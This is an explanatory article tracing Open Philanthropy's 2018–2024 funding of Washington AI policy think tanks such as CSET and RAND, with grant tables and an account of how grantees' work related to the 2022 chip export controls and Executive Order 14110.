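# Open Philanthropy's funding of Washington AI policy think tanks, 2018 to 2024

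## Why Open Philanthropy paid for AI policy advice

Between 2018 and 2024 the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy paid for much of the AI policy research by Washington think tanks. Most of the money went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened at Georgetown University in 2019, and to RAND, a much older research organisation with long ties to the US government. Smaller amounts went to the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Progress, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence and foreign policy think tank.

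A think tank researches public policy and advises the people who make it. It publishes reports and briefs officials in private, and its staff often go on to work in government. Much of what these think tanks wrote about AI concerned compute, the chips and computing power that developers need to train and run AI models. Few firms can make the most advanced chips, so governments can try to control who gets them. They usually do this through export controls, which limit what companies may sell abroad, in this case chips and the machines that make them. AI security, a related subject, means protecting AI models, especially their weights (the trained parameters a model needs to run), from theft and misuse.

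People now dispute whether the money bought influence over AI policy, but Open Philanthropy left a fairly complete written record of what it hoped to achieve.

### Who decides on a grant

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a university centre on philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz had helped create a separate organisation instead of hiring staff at Good Ventures. It took the name Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and said then that it had helped the pair give over $4 billion across all causes (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

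Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how grants are usually made. A staff member, the grant investigator, finds a possible recipient, looks into it for one to three months (four to six for complex commitments) and writes up the case for senior colleagues. If they agree, the organisation recommends the grant to a funder, such as Good Ventures, which makes its own legal checks and the formal decision. More than 99.5% of the grants that passed the internal stage were funded. The donors also have a say earlier in the process. Tuna chairs the board of the company whose staff recommend the grants, and Moskovitz sits on it, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*.

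Moskovitz and Tuna did not have to find every grant convincing. Under Open Philanthropy's published guidelines for programme officers, at least 90% of an officer's grantmaking should go to grants that Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. The remaining tenth could go ahead after basic checks. A published rationale is therefore good evidence of why the staff wanted a grant, but weaker evidence of what Moskovitz or Tuna thought of it.

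### The case for CSET

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch CSET. On the grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, it argued that officials would face growing demands to act if AI research kept advancing quickly. It said their responses, such as funding or regulating research, could greatly change AI's benefits and risks, in ways that depended on details hard to foresee in 2019. Open Philanthropy therefore thought it important that officials have good advice when those demands came, and it considered the lack of such advice one of the most important gaps it knew of in the field.

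The argument so far favours no particular AI policy, whether more regulation or less. But Open Philanthropy also thought that people in national security and foreign policy were often too focused on technological superiority, and that superiority is different from security. Being ahead does not prevent accidents or emergent effects, which arise from a whole system rather than from any single part. The page's examples of emergent effects are arms races and first strikes by a side that fears losing its weapons if it waits. Single-minded pursuit of superiority could make these dangers much worse. Open Philanthropy was paying for expertise, but it also hoped for officials who would worry more about accidents.

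Open Philanthropy credited this view to *Technology Roulette* (2018), a CNAS report by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. Danzig accepted that the US military had reasons to seek superiority, chiefly to deter its enemies. But deterrence works by changing an enemy's intentions, so it doesn't prevent mistakes. New technologies also spread soon after their invention, often to countries with lower safety standards, so the number of complex systems that can interact badly keeps growing. Danzig expected accidents, emergent effects and sabotage as a matter of course.

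Danzig put little faith in the standard remedy of having a human "in the loop" to approve a machine's actions. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) explains that a human is a poor check on a machine that also supplies the information for the decision. Danzig's historical example was 1914, when railways, telegraphs and mass mobilisation rewarded whichever power moved first. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia alone, his generals replied that they could not change the plans. Danzig wanted the military to design its systems with failure in mind, and to work with its opponents on shared controls, reporting and treaties.

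Open Philanthropy had paid for the report it was citing. In August 2017 it recommended $260,000 to CNAS so that Danzig could revise and publish a manuscript he had already drafted, hold a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. Its main reason was "broad alignment" with his concerns. In a footnote on the CSET page, Open Philanthropy said it had funded outreach about the report. That understates its role, because it wrote on the page for the 2018 renewal, *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk*, that the first grant had allowed Danzig to produce the report.

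The people involved formed a small circle. Helen Toner investigated the 2017 grant for Open Philanthropy, and by January 2019 she was CSET's director of strategy. Danzig's report reprints a checklist that Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, used when he ran IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Breaking Defense reported that before launching a programme, IARPA staff had to consider, among other things, whether they would regret having developed the technology if someone stole it. These ideas did not come from Open Philanthropy, since Danzig had his draft before the grant and Matheny was putting his questions to colleagues inside the government. Open Philanthropy seems to have looked for people with standing in the security world who already shared its worries, and paid to spread their views.

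### The reservations, and Matheny's departure

Open Philanthropy listed its doubts on the same page. It thought the risks of advanced AI were still so speculative that it might be too early for anyone to give useful advice. CSET might bring on regulation too soon by drawing attention to AI as a security matter, and the funder thought heavy government involvement could do harm at that stage. It also expected any new organisation to face unpredictable problems. Finally, it was relying heavily on Matheny. Its contacts in defence and intelligence rated him highly, and it believed he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. If he left, it "would need to reconsider" its support.

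Matheny left after about two years. In January 2021, while he was still in charge, Open Philanthropy had recommended a further $8 million in general support, which CSET could spend on any of its work. On 8 March, CSET announced that he was joining the White House. Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021) reported that he took senior posts on technology and national security at both the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. That August, Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.9 million in general support over three years. The short page for that grant contains nothing about Matheny's departure or the earlier condition.

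Open Philanthropy may well have reconsidered in private. Its procedure calls for a new investigation before a renewal, and by then it could judge CSET's results. CSET, now led by Dewey Murdick, counted more than 120 reports and over 50 full-time staff. Matheny's move could even count as a success, since one of CSET's founding goals was to prepare its people for key policy roles. But Open Philanthropy published no such reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell whether it applied its condition or dropped it.

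There is a little more evidence on whether the advice was useful. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grants and led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, named CSET's research on semiconductor supply chains among the work that had most informed his own thinking. Praise from the funder is little evidence that officials found the research useful, but it does suggest that CSET's ideas also influenced Open Philanthropy.

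### From expertise to particular rules

Three posts by Muehlhauser show the longer history of the fear of premature regulation. The first, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), reviews Open Philanthropy's grants and opens with a success story. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a study of the danger to its nuclear weapons, and Carnegie's president arranged for the researchers to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The senators then introduced a bill, which one of the researchers helped to draft, to secure and dismantle the weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser offered the case only as an example of how much technology policy can achieve, but it shows that the funder hoped to affect what governments do. His definition of the work he funded included "practice and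 influence" as well as research.

Muehlhauser had no bill to promote. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might give the lead in AI to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might help or hurt. He used the term "sign uncertainty" for doubt about whether reaching a goal would be good or bad, in addition to the ordinary doubt about whether anyone could reach it.

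A calculation in his notes shows why this matters to a funder. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. Now suppose the chance of doing nothing is 40%, and there is a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. The expected value falls to 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit, even though the grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm. Open Philanthropy practised what it called hits-based giving, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes. That approach can tolerate ineffective grants much more easily than harmful ones.

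Open Philanthropy mostly funded work that looked useful under almost any policy: research on how AI might develop, training and career support, and advice to governments, such as CSET's. Muehlhauser backed a few narrower aims, such as better methods for checking that AI systems are safe, but he wrote that he had no concrete list of policy goals because his expectations about their effects were still changing.

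Muehlhauser was franker the next year in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), a post for sympathisers. Longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter enormously, was the motive behind Open Philanthropy's AI grants. Muehlhauser wrote that he had struggled since about 2015 to find enough grants worth making. He estimated that only a few thousand people in the world were longtermists, and few of those had the right skills, so most of his grants supported people who did not share the outlook and might never have heard of it. Choosing grants was also hard because, after hundreds of hours of discussion with other veterans of the field, he found very little agreement on which goals were beneficial. They could not agree on whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk of human extinction.

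He advised readers to prepare by building credibility through years of service in government and elsewhere, so that they could help put good ideas into practice once someone had worked them out. He guessed that a period of crucial decisions would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060, and that security officials in the US and China would be among those deciding. The CSET grant follows the same logic on a larger scale.

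In April 2023 he published a list. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, recalled his earlier doubts, wrote that much had changed, and named twelve policies that he tentatively expected to reduce the risk. It came six months after the US government had imposed its chip controls of October 2022. Several of the ideas were far-reaching:

- **Licensing.** A company would need the government's permission to develop a frontier model, one whose general capabilities, or the compute that went into training it, exceed some threshold. It would need a licence to assemble a large cluster of advanced chips as well.
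- **Security features on chips.** Manufacturers would build in functions that let officials verify compliance with export controls, monitor activity without exposing trade secrets, limit how chips work together, or shut them down remotely in an emergency. Software updates could add some of this to existing chips, but features in the silicon would be harder to tamper with.
- **Tracking of chip stocks.** Officials would keep account of where the most capable chips are and who acquires them.

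The proposals depend on one another. A developer can easily evade a licensing requirement by training a model on chips that nobody knows about, and Muehlhauser thought security rules for frontier models would be hard to implement if the government did not know who was building those models. The other proposals included independent testing, incident reporting and clearer liability for harm.

This differs greatly from the worry of 2019. Muehlhauser still thought the US generally over-regulates, and he warned that any of the twelve ideas might prove harmful on closer study. He also stressed that the opinions were his own, not those of Open Philanthropy or Anthropic, the AI company on whose board he sat. The disclaimer is fair as a statement about official positions, but he ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in this area and the post appeared on its website. The post ended with a form for readers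 who could offer skills or money to support the ideas, and the answers went to him and some of his colleagues. His opinions very likely affected which grants he favoured after that.

It is harder to argue that the list explains the 2019 grant. The written record up to 2021 shows that Open Philanthropy feared early regulation and that its lead grantmaker was unsure which rules to want. This uncertainty was probably real, since Muehlhauser admitted the most confusion in the 2021 post, where he had the least reason to hide a programme from his readers. Still, a funder of policy research has every reason to appear to have no agenda, and the published reasons do vary with the audience. Longtermism is absent from the grant page, which CSET's staff reviewed before publication, but it appears in the notes of the 2020 review and runs throughout the 2021 post.

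These documents are evidence of Open Philanthropy's motives, but they cannot show whether those motives changed what any CSET analyst wrote or whether any official acted on the work.

### The funder's later account

In 2025 Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, and his colleague Emily Oehlsen looked back on the early grants in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. Much like the 2020 review, which they quote at length, they say that the funder did not know what to recommend, so it built institutions, supported talent and gave grantees room to disagree with it and with each other. They say its current work aims to make it easier to see what AI systems can do, to safeguard against the worst outcomes, and to help governments and others respond. They want regulation to be proportionate to the risk and are typically sceptical of rules aimed at smaller harms.

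The early part of this account matches the documents of the time, but its description of the years after 2021 is simpler than the record. Berger and Oehlsen name legislation they consider valuable, including California's SB 53, which requires large developers to adopt certain safety practices, but they don't mention licensing or chip tracking among their examples. Perhaps the institution never shared Muehlhauser's enthusiasm for those policies, or perhaps it had lost enthusiasm by 2025. The essay was also part of a series whose next part, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), appealed to other donors, and Berger and Oehlsen noted that AI safety work now faced well-financed opposition. This context makes the essay weaker evidence of past motives than a grant page from 2019.

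It also departs from the first case for CSET on superiority in AI. Berger and Oehlsen call it very important that democracies keep their competitive advantage in AI over authoritarian countries. This is compatible with the 2019 position, since one can want a lead and still fear the single-minded pursuit of it, and they count accidental escalation between militaries among the main dangers. But they do not mention Danzig's warning that pursuing a lead itself adds to the risk, a warning Open Philanthropy had once paid to bring before officials.

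## What the grant records show

Open Philanthropy published a short page for most of its grants, listing the recipient, amount, award month and focus area. Many of these grants also appear in Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, which held 2,289 entries in mid-2025.

The table covers awards to the six think tanks from 2018 to 2024. In the category column, "AI" means the area Open Philanthropy called Potential Risks from Advanced AI.

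| Recipient | Award date | Amount | Purpose | Category | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55,000,000 | Launch of the centre, over five years | AI | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8,000,000 | General support | AI | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38,920,000 | General support, over three years | AI | Good Ventures |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5,500,000 | Gift: policy training, research fund | AI | Good Ventures |
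| RAND | October 2023 | $10,500,000 | Gift: training, graduate school, China centre, research fund | AI | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | 2024 | $2,500,000 | Gift: policy training, research fund | AI | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | July 2024 | $5,000,000 | Gift: several initiatives | AI | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | 2024 | $6,000,000 | Gift: Technology and Security Policy Center | AI | Open Philanthropy |
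| CNAS | September 2018 | $400,352 | Richard Danzig's outreach on technological risk | Global catastrophic risks | Open Philanthropy |
| CNAS | unconfirmed | $24,350 | Planning of possible AI governance projects | AI | Open Philanthropy |
| CNAS | October 2020 | $116,744 | Paul Scharre's projects on AI and security | AI | Open Philanthropy |
| CNAS | September 2021 | $101,187 | Working group on military AI, over 18 months | AI | Open Philanthropy |
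| CNAS | July 2022 | $5,149,398 | AI policy and governance, over three years | AI | Good Ventures |
| Carnegie | March 2022 | $597,717 | Matt Sheehan's project on international AI governance, over two years | AI | Open Philanthropy |
| IAPS | January 2024 | $3,011,895 | Salaries and operating costs | AI | Good Ventures |
| IAPS | April 2024 | $828,049 | Salaries and operating costs | AI | Good Ventures |
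| Institute for Progress | October 2021 | $2,215,000 | Policy research and advocacy, over 18 months | Innovation policy | Open Philanthropy |
| Institute for Progress | March 2023 | $9,341,660 | General support, three grants over three years | Innovation policy | Open Philanthropy |

The date of the military AI grant comes from Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026), a third-party copy of the records.

### Adding up the awards

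CSET received three awards totalling $101.92 million, and RAND received five totalling $29.5 million. CNAS received about $5.4 million in AI grants, IAPS $3.8 million and Carnegie $0.6 million. The grants that Open Philanthropy labelled as AI total $141.2 million, of which CSET received 72%.

The label shows why the funder gave the money, which is not always what the recipient did with it. Open Philanthropy put the 2018 Danzig grant under the broader heading of global catastrophic risks, although it relied on Danzig's report when it argued for CSET. It put the Institute for Progress under innovation policy and described it as a think tank working on high-skill immigration, metascience (the study of how science works) and biosecurity. Neither of the institute's grant descriptions mentions AI. Since most of its money was general support, some of it could have paid for AI work, but the records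 don't include enough detail to estimate how much. Including the institute and the Danzig grant brings the total to $153.2 million.

RAND also received a gift for biosecurity, which Open Philanthropy reported as $14 million. Matheny, who had since become RAND's president, had discretion over how to spend it. The gift brings the total to $167.2 million.

The $141 million figure is the closest estimate of how much Open Philanthropy spent on AI policy research. The larger totals better measure how far the think tanks depended on one funder, since a grantee that fears losing its biosecurity money may be careful about AI too. Measuring that dependence would also mean counting a few smaller awards, such as $250,000 to CNAS for a report on the lessons of COVID-19 and $613,380 to Carnegie for a study of Chinese and Indian views on biosecurity.

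### Grants missing from the list

Open Philanthropy made at least one other AI grant to RAND, a planning grant of $30,751 for Andrew Lohn to explore methods of AI assurance (ways to establish that a system will behave as intended). It probably dates from 2020, because Longterm Wiki counts six AI grants to RAND starting in that year and the five gifts all came later. If so, Open Philanthropy was funding RAND's AI work on a very small scale while Matheny was still at CSET.

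The support for IAPS before 2024 is harder to trace. In 2024 Open Philanthropy gave $2.1 million to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, for a mixture of programmes that included animal welfare, global health and IAPS. It did not publish the share for each. But it had already paid Rethink Priorities for research on AI governance three times:

- $612,185 in July 2021, under a contract
- $2,728,319 in March 2022, over two years
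- $154,801 in April 2023, with a focus on hardware security features

The smallest of these grants went to Rethink Priorities in the same month that Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's lead grantmaker, published his twelve policy ideas, which included security features on chips. Rethink Priorities may not have got the idea from him, and the sum is tiny next to CSET's. Still, this is the closest match in the records between a policy he favoured and research that Open Philanthropy paid for.

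The Wilson Center, another Washington think tank, received $2,023,322 in January 2022 for an AI policy training programme. Adding that grant, the three awards to Rethink Priorities and the planning grant at RAND raises the AI total to about $147 million and lowers CSET's share to 69%. The total excludes pure advocacy groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, to which Open Philanthropy gave $3 million over two years.

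Even $147 million is best read as a minimum, because Open Philanthropy typically does not publish its contractor agreements, as it noted on the page for the 2021 contract. It bought that research partly to inform its own AI policy grantmaking. Outsiders cannot tell how much other work it bought in this way.

### Why published totals differ

Some of the disagreement comes from revisions to the grant amounts. Open Philanthropy first listed the main CNAS grant at $4,816,710 and raised it by about $333,000 in April 2024. In July 2024 it also raised the January 2024 grant to IAPS, which was originally $2,916,898. The largest change was to the Institute for Progress award of March 2023, which Good Ventures lists as a single grant of $7.8 million and Open Philanthropy later listed as three grants totalling $9.3 million. The original figures for these three entries add up to about $2 million less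 than the revised ones.

The records also contain clear inconsistencies. For the institute's 2021 grant, Good Ventures lists $2,115,000 in the amount field and $2,215,000 in the description beneath it. Open Philanthropy lists the higher figure in both places, so the lower one is probably a typing error. Copies of the records introduce more mistakes. Longterm Wiki lists the amount of the hardware security grant as $154,810, with two digits swapped, although the description below it has the correct figure.

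A bigger discrepancy concerns RAND. Longterm Wiki's *RAND Corporation AI Policy Research — cumulative-funding* (2026) puts Open Philanthropy's AI funding there at about $34.5 million over six grants, but the five gifts and the planning grant total $29.5 million. The difference is almost exactly the size of the July 2024 gift, which suggests that someone counted that gift twice. There is no breakdown to confirm this, and the site's automated check marked the figure as unverifiable.

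CSET's account of its renewal doesn't match the grant records either. In 2021 CSET announced that Open Philanthropy had agreed to increase its grant by $42 million, bringing its total funds to more than $100 million from 2019 to 2025. The August 2021 grant was about $3 million less than that increase, and the two 2021 grants together were about $5 million more. Open Philanthropy's three awards do total more than $100 million, but the earlier $55 million grant plus $42 million is only $97 million. CSET must have counted something else, perhaps the January grant or money from other donors.

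### When the money came

By award date, nearly all of the AI money from 2019 to 2021 went to CSET. In 2022, the six think tanks received only about $5.7 million, which went to CNAS and Carnegie. RAND received $16 million in 2023 and $13.5 million in 2024, together 88% of the AI money awarded to the six in those two years.

Award dates exaggerate the break, because Open Philanthropy assigns each multi-year grant to a single month. If CSET had spent the launch grant evenly over five years and the August 2021 grant evenly over three, it would have had about $11 million a year from the first and $13 million from the second. The grants overlapped in 2023, so CSET would have had about $24 million to spend that year, while RAND was receiving $16 million. But CSET expected its funding to last until 2025, and $101.92 million spread over those seven years is only about $14.6 million a year, roughly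 level with RAND in 2023. Determining which estimate is closer would require both organizations' accounts.

Open Philanthropy awarded about 65% of the $141 million to think tanks that Matheny was running at the time, with $63 million going to CSET and $29.5 million to RAND under the AI heading. In its entry for the first RAND gift, Good Ventures attributed the gift partly to Open Philanthropy's admiration for his work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House. His leadership cannot explain all the funding, since CSET's largest renewal came after he had left, but the pattern resembles the earlier choice of Danzig.

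### What the recipients could do with it

The terms of a grant matter for influence because they determine who chooses the research subject. About 75% of the AI money went to CSET and IAPS to support each organisation as a whole, counting the grant that launched CSET. The gifts to RAND made up another 21%. The remaining 4% or so went to CNAS and Carnegie for narrower purposes.

CSET presented its funding as a source of independence. Murdick, Matheny's successor, said in the CSET announcement that the funding let researchers pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term project deliverables. According to CSET's *Funding Policy*, the centre chooses topics based on policymakers' questions and its staff's own judgement, and does not advocate for policies. CSET has an obvious interest in making these claims, but the terms of the grants are consistent with them. Open Philanthropy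 did intend the 2021 grants particularly for work on security and AI, but that is a very broad subject, and CSET already worked on it.

A funder that doesn't choose topics can still have influence if the recipient cannot easily replace its money. CSET's donor list allows a rough estimate of how much it depended on Open Philanthropy, the only donor in the band for $10 million or more. Six others, including Google.org, the Musk Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation, gave between $1 million and $10 million, and the rest gave less. If the bands cover all gifts to date, Open Philanthropy's $102 million is at least 61% of CSET's donations. That is its share if every other donor gave the maximum for its band, about $66 million in total. If they all gave the minimum, about $8 million in total, its share is 93%.

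Open Philanthropy made its gifts to RAND to be spent at Matheny's discretion, and later described how he had used them. He used the October 2023 gift for a technology policy training programme, the Pardee RAND Graduate School, a new centre for the study of China and a fund for research that policymakers could use. He allocated all of the $6 million gift to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Open Philanthropy did not say whether it had discussed these uses with him beforehand. A grantmaker that knows and trusts a recipient may have little need to attach conditions, so the discretion given to Matheny is only modest evidence that Open Philanthropy was indifferent to how he spent the money.

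Project grants gave Open Philanthropy the most direct say in the work it funded, but they were small. Its $101,187 grant to CNAS paid for a working group of technical and policy experts from the US, Russia, China and Europe to look for confidence-building measures for military AI, which are steps that states can take to avoid miscalculation and conflict. This topic was close to Danzig's worry about accidents between rival powers. The much larger CNAS grant of 2022 was for AI policy and governance in general, which gave the think tank considerable freedom in how to use the money.

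None of the grant descriptions names a law or regulation for the recipient to promote. Of the six grantees, only the Institute for Progress received a grant expressly for advocacy as well as research, and Open Philanthropy named immigration and scientific research as the policy areas for that grant. If Open Philanthropy steered its grantees towards particular AI rules, it did so by choosing whom to fund, or in conversations that do not appear in these records.

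Open Philanthropy renewed its support for four of the think tanks in 2025. In April it recommended $11.5 million over two years for IAPS, about three times what IAPS had received in its own name in 2024. It also recommended $443,732 that month for Sheehan's project at Carnegie, which had applied through an open call for proposals. RAND received another $2.5 million gift in May, and CNAS received $8.3 million in June for a programme on AI security and stability.

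## How grantees' work reached rules on chips and AI security

The grant descriptions don't name any rule for grantees to promote, so evidence that Open Philanthropy's money affected policy has to come from the grantees' proposals and their staff's careers. Two American measures provide the most evidence. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips, almost three years after CSET began to publish on the subject. A year later President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which RAND had helped draft. The order required developers of the largest AI models to report to the government.

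### What the chip controls restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced the chip rules on 7 October 2022. Exporters now needed a licence to send certain high-performance chips, or computers containing them, to China, and officials would refuse most applications by default. The requirement applied to commercial buyers as well as the military.

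The rules also targeted China's ability to make such chips itself. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), exporters needed a licence to supply factories in China that made advanced chips. Logic chips, which perform calculations, counted as advanced at 16 or 14 nanometres or smaller (smaller figures mean newer manufacturing generations). Officials would refuse licences by default for Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case for those owned by multinationals. Americans also needed a licence to help these factories produce chips, even if they exported nothing.

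Most advanced chip factories are outside the United States, so a rule limited to American exports would have been easy to avoid. The Bureau therefore relied on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the chip controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) by citing China's use of advanced computing to design weapons, modernise its military and monitor its citizens. It added that China was merging civilian and military industry, which made it hard to tell who would end up using a chip. Open Philanthropy's case for funding CSET had rested on different concerns, mainly accidents and arms races.

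### What CSET had proposed

Saif Khan, a CSET research fellow, made an early case for controls on chipmaking equipment. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, identified photolithography, which uses light to print circuits onto silicon, as the main weak point in China's supply chain. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential machines. Khan argued that if those two countries and the United States cut off advanced equipment, China's factories would eventually make chips no smaller than 90 nanometres, while leading AI chips needed 16 or smaller. The US already required licences for many of these machines but often granted them, so he raised the option of a presumption of denial. He also warned that controls could reduce equipment makers' revenue and provoke retaliation. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies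 for Advanced Computer Chips*, made a similar argument for a Brookings audience.

*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, January 2021) gave the most detailed version. The US and its allies would first deny China the equipment to build advanced chip factories. If that worked, China would have to keep importing its best chips from them, and they could then refuse to sell to particular users, such as the Chinese military. The table compares Khan's proposals with the 2022 rules.

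| Subject | Khan's 2021 proposal | October 2022 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment for Chinese-owned factories | Presume denial, jointly with allies | Presume denial; US acted after consulting allies |
| Threshold for logic chips | 28 or 16 nm the more sustainable choices | 16 or 14 nm |
| Foreign-owned factories in China | Possible exemption, with conditions | Case-by-case decisions |
| Advanced chips | Deny to the state, military, supercomputing entities and rights abusers; permit civilian sales | Licence for all of China, usually with presumed denial |
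| Chips made abroad with US technology | Foreign direct product rule, used sparingly | Foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and supercomputers |

The equipment controls are close to what Khan recommended, but the chip controls are much stricter. He thought broad controls on chips could "severely and irreparably harm" the American industry, because Chinese customers spent far more on foreign chips than Beijing spent on subsidies. He also wanted all the producing countries to apply controls together, but the Bureau described its new chip control as unilateral.

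The rules covered only high-performance chips and left most civilian trade alone, which brings them a little closer to CSET's advice. Khan had also suggested a special regime for AI chips, in which exporters would report who bought them and how many, and governments would then restrict buyers who used them unsafely or for military purposes. But the Commerce Department restricted every Chinese buyer from the start, which CSET's main paper on the subject had advised against.

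Khan proposed the reporting of AI chip sales more than two years before Muehlhauser included a similar idea, tracking chip stocks, in his twelve policy ideas of April 2023. Muehlhauser had already praised CSET's chip research, so the funder may well have got the idea from its grantee.

### From CSET to the White House

CSET also had a route to the government through Matheny, who left it and went to work in the White House. He left the White House in June 2022, about four months before the rules came out, but he had contact with Alan Estevez, who took charge of the Bureau that spring and would issue them. In *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, Estevez recalled a breakfast with Matheny and Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology.

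Matheny also brought in Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes the arrangement, using records released under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to the government. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits and the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers covered the cost of his government work, although Open Philanthropy had funded CSET.

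The evidence that Buchanan shaped the chip controls is weaker. The Examiner cites the news site Semafor, which called him one of the "key architects" of the effort to restrict chip exports. That is a journalist's judgement, and the account of the released records concerns his hiring and pay. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had carefully obeyed the law and the government's ethics requirements, and that he had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner cautioned that ties to CSET do not mean the think tank or its donors dictated anyone's views.

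Khan also went into government. He handled semiconductor and AI policy at the National Security Council and later advised the Commerce Secretary, according to *Saif Khan*, a profile from the Institute for Progress, which he has since joined. His career is probably the most direct link between CSET's chip research and the officials responsible for chip policy. But we can't tell from his job titles who argued for a particular clause, and if he did work on the rules, he either changed his mind about civilian sales or was overruled.

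### Other causes of the controls

Governments had begun restricting China's access to chip technology before Khan's 2021 paper. In 2019 the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to ship the most advanced photolithography machines, which only ASML makes, to China. In 2020 the US used an expanded foreign direct product rule to cut off Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, from chips made with American tools. Khan described both steps in his paper, so he was partly recommending that governments extend existing restrictions.

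Others gave similar advice. By January 2020 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, had recommended targeted controls on chipmaking equipment, preferably with the Netherlands and Japan (Abdelhady 2020, *National Security Commission on AI Recommends Export Controls on Semiconductor Hardware*). This is weaker evidence that the idea arose independently because the same few people were advising the government through several channels. Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists a seat on the commission among his former posts.

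Senior officials had their own reasons to restrict chip exports. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave a speech on technology policy on 16 September 2022. *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), by the law firm Covington, treats the speech as a preview of the rules. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) calls Sullivan an architect of the controls. The Commerce Department was by then restricting individual companies. Rhodium Group's *Running Target* cites a Reuters report of 11 September that the department meant to formalise limits on chip sales by AMD and Nvidia and on equipment sales by three American manufacturers.

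Career officials and appointees with no obvious ties to CSET were also involved. Thomas Krueger, for example, coordinated export control policy at the National Security Council from 2020 to 2022, according to Just Security's page on him. He started before Biden took office and before Matheny or Buchanan arrived.

The US would probably have tightened its controls on Chinese chipmaking without CSET. The think tank more plausibly affected how officials did it, by working out which machines China could not replace and by supplying people who understood the supply chain. This is an inference from the timing and content of the papers. The Bureau did not credit any think tank in its explanation of the rules.

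### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Section 4 covers AI safety and security, and the Federal Register (2023) contains the full text. It told the Commerce Secretary to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general models that could also threaten national security. The companies had to describe:

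- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who held the model's weights, and how they kept them from theft
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous

Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power as well.

Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological data was 10^23. The duty also covered clusters whose machines sat in one data centre with fast connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. Real training is slower, but even at 40% of the theoretical speed it would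 take only about 29 days. Officials would therefore know about any cluster in the country that could train a reportable model in roughly a month.

Unlike licensing, these provisions of the order did not require a company to get permission to train or release a model. Muehlhauser had favoured licensing that April, and people at two of the grantees supported it.

### RAND's part in the order

One of those people was Jeff Alstott, a RAND information scientist who had worked at IARPA and in the Biden White House. On 19 April 2023 he emailed a detailed licensing plan to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by eBay's Pierre Omidyar. He wrote that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties and that it was not a RAND report, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed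 network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) revealed the email. A RAND spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed its contents and said Alstott had wanted privacy because the plan was not final.

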